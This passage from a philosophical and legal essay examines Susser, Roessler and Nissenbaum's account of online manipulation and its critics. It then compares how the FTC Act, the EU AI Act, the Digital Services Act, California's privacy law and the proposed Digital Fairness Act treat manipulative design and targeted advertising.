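This helps to explain who is likely to suffer most, more than why manipulation is harmful. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum contrast online manipulation, which targets weaknesses specific to one person, with billboards and television commercials, which mostly play on weaknesses that nearly everyone has. But native advertising can also exploit a common weakness, the habit of trusting the format of a page, and so can mislead a reader about whom the advertiser knows nothing.

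### Always harmful, but not always wrong

If manipulation harms the process of deciding, it does so even when the decision turns out well. In the policy paper, Susser and colleagues imagine a manipulator who subtly gets someone to eat better, exercise and work hard. The target is healthier and perhaps richer, but the manipulator has made him "opaque to himself". They compare him to someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it has gone. That person would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious.

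Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum claim that manipulation always does some harm. They don't conclude from this that the manipulator acted wrongly, because a benefit can outweigh the harm, for example if manipulating someone is the only way to save their life. They expect such cases to be rare and worry more that manipulation will become an ordinary part of life.

"Always" still seems too strong. The man whose habit vanished would want an explanation, but once he had one, he might have no further complaint. Friends who plan a surprise party may spend weeks covertly influencing where the guest of honour goes and when. It would be odd to say that they harmed her slightly but the party made up for it. The authors could insist that the friends did harm her, but such a small harm wouldn't explain why manipulation is serious.

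### Three objections

Susser and colleagues answer three objections. One is that nobody can tell whether a particular choice was autonomous, so nobody can tell whether manipulation took place. They propose judging the practice by what the influencer was trying to do rather than by what went on in the target's head.

That is sensible advice for a regulator, who can examine documents and designs but not users' thoughts. It could also cover Cambridge Analytica, however poor its profiles were. But it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. A failed attempt leaves the target's autonomy intact, so a manipulative practice may be objectionable because of the risk it imposes, as dangerous driving is.

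Susser's later work supports the focus on practices. In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi (2021) say that many ethical concerns about targeted advertising, digital nudges and recommender systems don't depend on whether the technology works as its designers promised. They say critics worry about how a technology influences people and whose interests that influence serves. The concern about whose interests are served sounds closer to Calo than the 2019 article does, and Susser and Grimaldi discuss economic harms, privacy and harms to knowledge alongside autonomy.

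*Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, a paper for the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, uses evidence about targeted advertising to argue against the claim that people have little or no control over such influence. Susser and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that claim, since they say manipulation rarely deprives anyone of self-control completely.

Another objection is that the target might have made the same choice anyway. The authors reply that manipulation interferes with how someone decides, whatever the result. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do better. The example shows that people value choosing for themselves, but in it the decorator would make the choice, whereas someone who sees a covert advertisement for a sofa she was already going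 to buy still chooses it herself. The quotation fits better in the policy paper, where the authors use it to show that a good outcome isn't enough.

The reply seems right as long as the influence contributed to the decision. Suppose a man would have given to a charity out of conviction, but a covert appeal to his guilt prompts him to give first. He gives the same amount, but for a reason that somebody planted. If the appeal had no effect on his thinking, his autonomy was unaffected. Telling these two cases apart brings back the problem of evidence.

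The remaining objection is that social context shapes every choice, so it is hard to say what makes manipulation different. The article's example is girls who hear that women are "better suited" to careers other than medicine or engineering. Susser and colleagues reply that online manipulators target individuals using information about each one, and that it is easy to see who benefits, whereas it can be hard to tell who benefits from a stereotype.

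Those differences are real, but they don't show that the girls lose less autonomy. They may lose more, since a career matters more than most purchases. "Online Manipulation" might have done better to appeal to intent. A manipulator hides what he is doing on purpose, while many people who repeat a stereotype believe it. That makes the manipulator easier to blame, but it doesn't make the injury worse.

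### From voters to democracy

The authors think manipulation also threatens democracy, because democratic institutions are supposed to reflect decisions that citizens have made for themselves. In the policy paper, they say that autonomy is "writ small what democracy is writ large". In the article, they suggest that political decisions need stronger protection than consumer ones. They add that a few companies control the tools of manipulation, which makes existing imbalances of power worse.

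This argument conflates two claims. The first, which follows from the paper's account, is that if manipulation decides someone's vote, the vote doesn't fully express her own decision, and an election that counts it works less well even if the same candidate wins. The second is that manipulation changes who governs, which depends on how many voters it moves and in which directions. The doubts about Cambridge Analytica show how hard that is to establish. People have also always voted partly out of habit and fear, so democracy evidently doesn't need every vote to be fully autonomous, and the comparison with a single person doesn't show how many need to be.

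The point about concentrated power may be the better one. A company that could secretly steer millions of voters would have a power that no one had granted it, even if it never changed an election result. Benn and Lazar (2022) focus on this sort of worry in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*. They argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are all stronger when directed at social structures than at what one party does to another, and that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy. If they are right, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum were too quick to say that structural conditions need different theoretical tools.

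### Can a manipulated person be autonomous?

Later in 2019, Klenk and the communication researcher Jeff Hancock replied to the policy paper in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They take Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum to hold that manipulation necessarily undermines autonomy, just as a bachelor is necessarily unmarried. Klenk and Hancock think the link is at most like the one between bottles and plastic, since many bottles are plastic but you have to check whether a particular one is.

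Part of their evidence for this reading is mistaken. They say the policy paper defines manipulation as covert influence that stops people from slowing down and reflecting, but the phrase they quote comes from its description of what nutrition labels encourage. The reading still seems fair, because Susser and colleagues say in the policy paper that manipulation always carries a harm and that its harms all come from violating the target's autonomy.

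The counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, designed to free people from social expectations. It reminds users of their goals, points out where convention may have shaped them and prompts users to think again, partly in light of reasons its algorithm rates as good. Cordula, an avid user, stops seeing several old friends because those friendships seemed merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon instead. She is content with this. Klenk and Hancock say that she is autonomous, because she responds to reasons and endorses her motives, but that she also seems manipulated, because the app's hold over her seems so overpowering and illegitimate.

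This objection has little force against the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk and Hancock set the question of covertness aside in a footnote, and the app openly does what Cordula installed it to do. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, it persuaded her, perhaps badly. It would be manipulating her if it secretly favoured prompts that separate people from their friends, because lonely users renew their subscriptions. But if Cordula found out, she might well stop endorsing her choices, and then it would no longer be clear that she was autonomous.

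Klenk and Hancock also have an argument that doesn't rely on the app. Whenever someone endorses an action, one can ask how she came to endorse it, whether those grounds were her own, and so on without end. Manipulation could have occurred at any stage, and a theory that required every stage to be free of it would make autonomy much too hard to achieve.

Klenk and Hancock argue that manipulation need not undermine autonomy, and the paper's own story about the calorie posts supports them better than Breakthrough does. Your friends manipulated you by the paper's definition, but you would stand by your reason for staying sober if anyone asked, so you acted autonomously by the paper's test. Unless Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum tighten that test, Klenk and Hancock seem to be right.

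Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could make the weaker claim that manipulation often undermines autonomy. That would still support much of what they say about advertising and elections, but they would need evidence about particular practices. Klenk and Hancock call for research on the experiences that lead people to feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. But feelings are a poor guide to influence that people haven't noticed. It would be more useful to tell people exactly how someone influenced them and see whether they still stand by their choices.

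### Sunstein on welfare

Sunstein gives welfare more weight than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), a chapter of his book on the subject, he argues that manipulation is wrong for two separate reasons. The first, which is Kantian and close to their view, is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second, which concerns welfare, is that manipulators replace people's choices with their own, though they usually know less about those people's lives. He made a version of the second argument in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), where he traced it to John Stuart Mill's harm principle.

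On the welfare argument, autonomy matters because people tend to do better when they decide for themselves. Someone who holds this view can agree with everything the policy paper says about how lost autonomy leads to lost welfare, and still think welfare is what counts. The two views differ over manipulators who mean well and do know better. Even there, Sunstein's view is close to that of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. He thinks well-motivated but manipulative nudges can undermine autonomy and dignity, certainly if people haven't consented to them. But he also thinks a manipulative act might be good, such as manipulating your spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health.

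Having both grounds makes it easier to explain why cheating a customer is worse than planning a surprise party. The welfare argument is weaker online, however, because it depends on outsiders knowing less than the chooser, and a platform may know about a weakness that its user has never noticed. The platform may still not know what is good for her, and a company with something to sell may have little reason to find out. But the argument then depends less on the chooser knowing more than on Calo's point about divergent interests.

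Sunstein also describes a harm that hiddenness doesn't explain. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he cites research in which students wanted to be paid perhaps $50 or $100 to give up social media for a month, but would pay to be off it if everyone else in their group also left. He calls this a product trap, and says that people can be manipulated into one. These students seem to know why they stay. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reasonably deny that this is manipulation, but the example shows that people can be worse off online even when no one hides an influence from them.

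### Autonomy without manipulators

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, also treats the harm as one to autonomy but does not rely on manipulation to identify it. In Graff's example, Alice scrolls through her friends' party photographs on a fictional site called Sharely and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. An advertisement for a ticket seller appears, and she buys tickets to see a band she vaguely likes. An algorithm has learned that this sequence works on people like her. Graff thinks manipulation requires an intention that is hard to attribute to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Graff thinks it is better to ask whether the company predictably put its users' autonomy at risk when it could have refrained, which would be a kind of negligence.

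Graff's account covers the recommender system that makes teenagers unhappy without anyone having planned it. Graff also sets a higher standard for autonomy. People must be able to respond to genuine reasons for acting, and the reasons they act on must fit their wider commitments and plans. Alice could easily explain roughly why she bought the tickets, so she would probably pass the test in "Online Manipulation", but Graff would also ask whether the concert fits the life she is trying to lead. That standard may be too demanding, since many good evenings have nothing to do with anyone's plans. Graff identifies features of social media algorithms that should prompt a closer look, but offers no clear-cut way to recognise the wrongful cases.

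## What do the authors ask of law and policy, and what has the law done?

"Online Manipulation" concludes with general directions for lawmakers, not specific rules or a draft statute. Susser and colleagues call the paper a starting point for working out how to deal with the threat of manipulation online.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum want lawmakers to judge an influence by the sphere of life in which it occurs. Americans tolerate more interference in what they buy than in how they vote, and the authors agree that political decisions need stronger protection. They expect much debate about the workplace, where employers increasingly use software to manage people.

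They also want the law to stop relying on individuals to manage their own data. American privacy law mostly leaves people to look after themselves, which assumes they know where their data goes and what the risks are. That assumption fails when influence is hidden, so the authors say people "simply cannot be left alone to fend off these incursions". They would start by holding accountable the few powerful companies that control most of the tools.

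Finally, they want people to stop tolerating manipulative advertising just because it is familiar. They say some targeting may be acceptable, but there is a line even advertisers should not cross, though they don't say exactly where it is. They suspect that researchers have focused too much on advertising because it is the visible part of a larger problem.

In *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, Zard (2024) makes the opposite complaint, that writing about online manipulation in general, such as the article, has drawn attention away from advertising based on records of what people do online. Zard's narrower focus is probably more useful to legislators, because it is easier to write a rule about one business practice than about all hidden influence.

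### The policy paper's suggestions

In the policy paper, Susser and colleagues make four suggestions, which they admit some readers will find moderate. Governments should curtail digital surveillance, because manipulators need data to find people's weaknesses. Governments should also question personalisation as an excuse for collecting that data. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2019 that Facebook needs to understand people's interests because they want relevant advertisements. The authors reply that the same techniques allow companies to personalise prices and work schedules, so the benefits may not outweigh the harms. The other two suggestions are to promote awareness of manipulation and, as in the article, to attend to context.

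Curtailing surveillance would be most effective against influence timed to someone's mood or debts, and less effective against chatbots like those Hackenburg and colleagues tested, whose success in changing people's opinions depended little on personal information.

### Ohm's proposals

Ohm was more specific in his Jotwell review of May 2019. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a central US consumer-protection law, bars deceptive and unfair practices. Ohm proposed that Congress add manipulative practices to that list, using the authors' definition.

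This would change what the commission has to prove. To establish that a practice is unfair, it must now show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under the authors' definition, it would only have to show that a reasonable person should expect the strategy to result in manipulation. That would make cases easier to bring. But the authors also think some manipulation is justified, so the statute would need exceptions that their definition doesn't provide.

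Companies often rely on a user's past click on "I agree" as consent. Ohm also wanted every privacy law that accepts such consent to include a "no dark patterns" proviso, which would invalidate consent obtained through manipulative design.

Congress has not added the third prohibition. Senators introduced a related bill, the DETOUR Act, in April 2019 and again in July 2023, as Brenncke recounts in *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023). The bill would have stopped large online companies from getting consent through interfaces that impair users' autonomy. The commission has still achieved a good deal with its existing powers. It sued Amazon in 2023 over how it enrolled people in Prime and obstructed their attempts to cancel, and Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025.

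### Educating the public or restraining companies

Klenk worries that the authors' definition would misdirect policy. If manipulation has to be hidden, a government can fight it by making companies more open or by making the public more observant. Klenk expects governments to choose the second, because educating the public is politically easier than legislating against the perpetrators. In principle, if the public saw through every trick, there would be no manipulation under this definition, even if companies carried on as before.

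The authors say in their article that individuals can't be left to cope with online manipulation alone, and two of the four suggestions in their policy paper are about what companies do with data. They also doubt that privacy notices can protect people, because a notice short enough to read leaves out important information and a complete one overwhelms the reader.

Still, Klenk's worry has some basis in the policy paper, where Susser and colleagues say that any response must involve a drive to increase awareness. They end by calling for people to have more "awareness, understanding, and savvy".

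Whether that would help depends on what people are told. Detailed warnings about a chatbot's tactics, like those Smith and colleagues tested, seem to help much more than a "Sponsored" label. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can even deepen users' trust in it. Few companies will volunteer detailed warnings about their own sales tactics, so useful education would probably require governments to regulate companies anyway.

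### The EU's AI Act

Suppose an app infers from a fifteen-year-old's messages that she feels worthless tonight, and picks that moment to show her an advertisement for make-up. Facebook's leaked document described something close to this. On the authors' account it is clearly manipulative, because she can see the advertisement but not why it appeared then.

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, in effect since February 2025, might apply to online manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to "age,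 disability or a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, manipulative techniques include some that people are aware of but can't control or resist. A chatbot that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink, as Adams tempted Wilson, could therefore fall under the ban, though Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation.

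The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation. The European Commission takes a broader view in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025. A system can be covered even if nobody intended it to learn manipulative techniques and it picked them up from its training data or by gaming human feedback. This comes closer to covering the recommender system that learns to make teenagers unhappy, which the authors' definition leaves out.

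In other respects the Act is narrower than the authors' account. They say people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway, but Article 5(1)(a) requires a changed decision. They also think manipulation harms people even when the decision turns out well, but the Act requires significant harm to follow.

Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't prohibit the app's treatment of the teenager. Her age brings her within the provision, but it also requires significant harm, and buying a lipstick doesn't meet that requirement. If the app were selling diet pills to a girl with an eating disorder, the harm might well be significant. The Commission's guidelines include a similar example involving adults, in which an AI system targets people in desperate financial situations with predatory financial products.

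Krook thinks that in principle the Act covers harm that builds up slowly, but that it is unlikely to prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health over months of conversations that each seem insignificant.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing, organising or operating their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". A breach does not require proof of further harm.

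Brenncke notes that neither the Act's recitals nor its legislative history explains what "manipulates" means. He draws partly on Susser and colleagues' account to conclude that manipulation must be intentional and covert. This shows the account's influence on a legal scholar, but not on the Act's drafters. Brenncke's reading also makes little practical difference, because the rest of Article 25 covers other distortions of choice, which, under the recitals, may occur "either on purpose or in effect".

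Article 25 also covers influence that isn't hidden. Its examples include nagging people with repeated requests and making a service harder to leave than to join (the "roach motel"). Brenncke sensibly adds that a difference in difficulty should matter only if it's enough to deter people from leaving. Someone who can join with one click and cancel with two has lost no autonomy.

The Commission has enforced the article at least once. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity. That was a fairly simple case of deception, so it didn't test what "manipulates" covers.

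Article 25 may not help the teenager, because it excludes practices that EU consumer and data-protection law already cover, and her advertisement may be one of them. But Article 28(2) of the same Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. If the app is a platform and knows her age, the advertisement is illegal whatever her mood, even if the app tells her exactly why she is seeing it. Article 28(2), which doesn't mention manipulation, protects her best, and it is the kind of narrow rule that Zard's argument supports.

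### California

California's voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act in November 2020. Brenncke describes it as the first legislation to address dark patterns explicitly. The Act defines a dark pattern as an interface that has "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the Act, agreement that a company obtains through a dark pattern is not consent. This rule closely resembles Ohm's proviso, although that doesn't show that anyone took it from him.

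The definition refers to autonomy, as Susser and colleagues do, but it depends on a design's effect rather than on whether anyone hid the influence. Under the state's regulations, a company's intent is relevant but not decisive. If a company learns that its interface impairs people's choices and doesn't change it, it may be using a dark pattern even if it never meant to impair them. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't clearly cover that case.

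In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for breaking the rules on how companies present choices. Refusing advertising cookies on Honda's website took two steps, while accepting them took one. Nothing about this was hidden, and Brenncke might doubt that one extra step impaired anyone's autonomy.

California's definition of a dark pattern does little about the advertisement aimed at the teenager, because it governs how companies obtain consent and offer choices about data. It may matter earlier, when a business wants to sell her data or share it for advertising across different services. If the business knows she is under sixteen, it needs her consent, and consent obtained through a dark pattern is invalid. An app that relies only on what it has learned about her itself doesn't need this consent.

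The table compares what each definition or law requires.

| | Hidden? | Exploits a vulnerability? | Targeted? | Intended? | Harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in the article | Yes | Usually, but not required | No, but worse if so | Yes | No |
| Manipulation in the policy paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No | No | Partly: "purposefully" | Significant harm, actual or likely |
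| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No | Yes, of listed kinds | No | No | Significant harm, actual or likely |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | No | No | No | No, but a material effect on choice |
| California's definition | No | No | No | No | No, but a substantial effect on choice |

None of these laws requires the influence to be hidden, although both of the paper's definitions do. Legislators had a practical reason to leave this requirement out, since a regulator can measure how many people give up trying to cancel a subscription but would find it much harder to show what those people were aware of while they tried. The authors' advice to judge practices rather than individual cases would reduce that difficulty, but a regulator would still have to show that the company was trying to conceal something.

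### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

European law protects the fifteen-year-old mainly because of her age. A twenty-year-old who feels just as worthless has much less protection, unless the advertisement leads to significant harm. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might help her, but it generally judges a practice by its effect on the "average consumer". Brenncke notes that many scholars take this consumer to be rational, which makes it hard to object to a practice that exploits irrationality.

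On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface, and would also close the gap left by Article 25's exclusions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements, and could add new designs to a blacklist without new legislation.

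Apple, Google, TikTok and others had opposed the idea, telling the Commission's consultation that existing law already dealt with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The case of the twenty-year-old suggests that existing law doesn't fully deal with them.

The proposal would help her somewhat. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a group such as the young or the disabled. This is close to what Susser and colleagues call individual vulnerability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and one bad evening may not be grave enough.

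The Commission also considered a rule that would have fitted her case much better. The preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. This is close to the policy paper's definition of manipulation, but it doesn't require the influence to be covert. The proposed Article 12 leaves out this ban. It prohibits advertising based on profiling only if the trader is reasonably sure that the person is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information.

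In one example from the policy paper, a psychiatrist advertises to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. Article 12 would probably prohibit this because the targeting relies on inferences about health. In another example, a bank advertises high-interest loans to people who are desperate for money. Financial desperation is not sensitive data in this sense, so anyone challenging the ads would have to rely on the proposal's general rules or show significant harm under the AI Act.

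Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes several things in the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Klenk feared a similar outcome, but defining manipulation as hidden influence can't be the cause here, because the proposal doesn't contain that definition. Legislators may find it easier to ask more of users than of companies, however they define manipulation.
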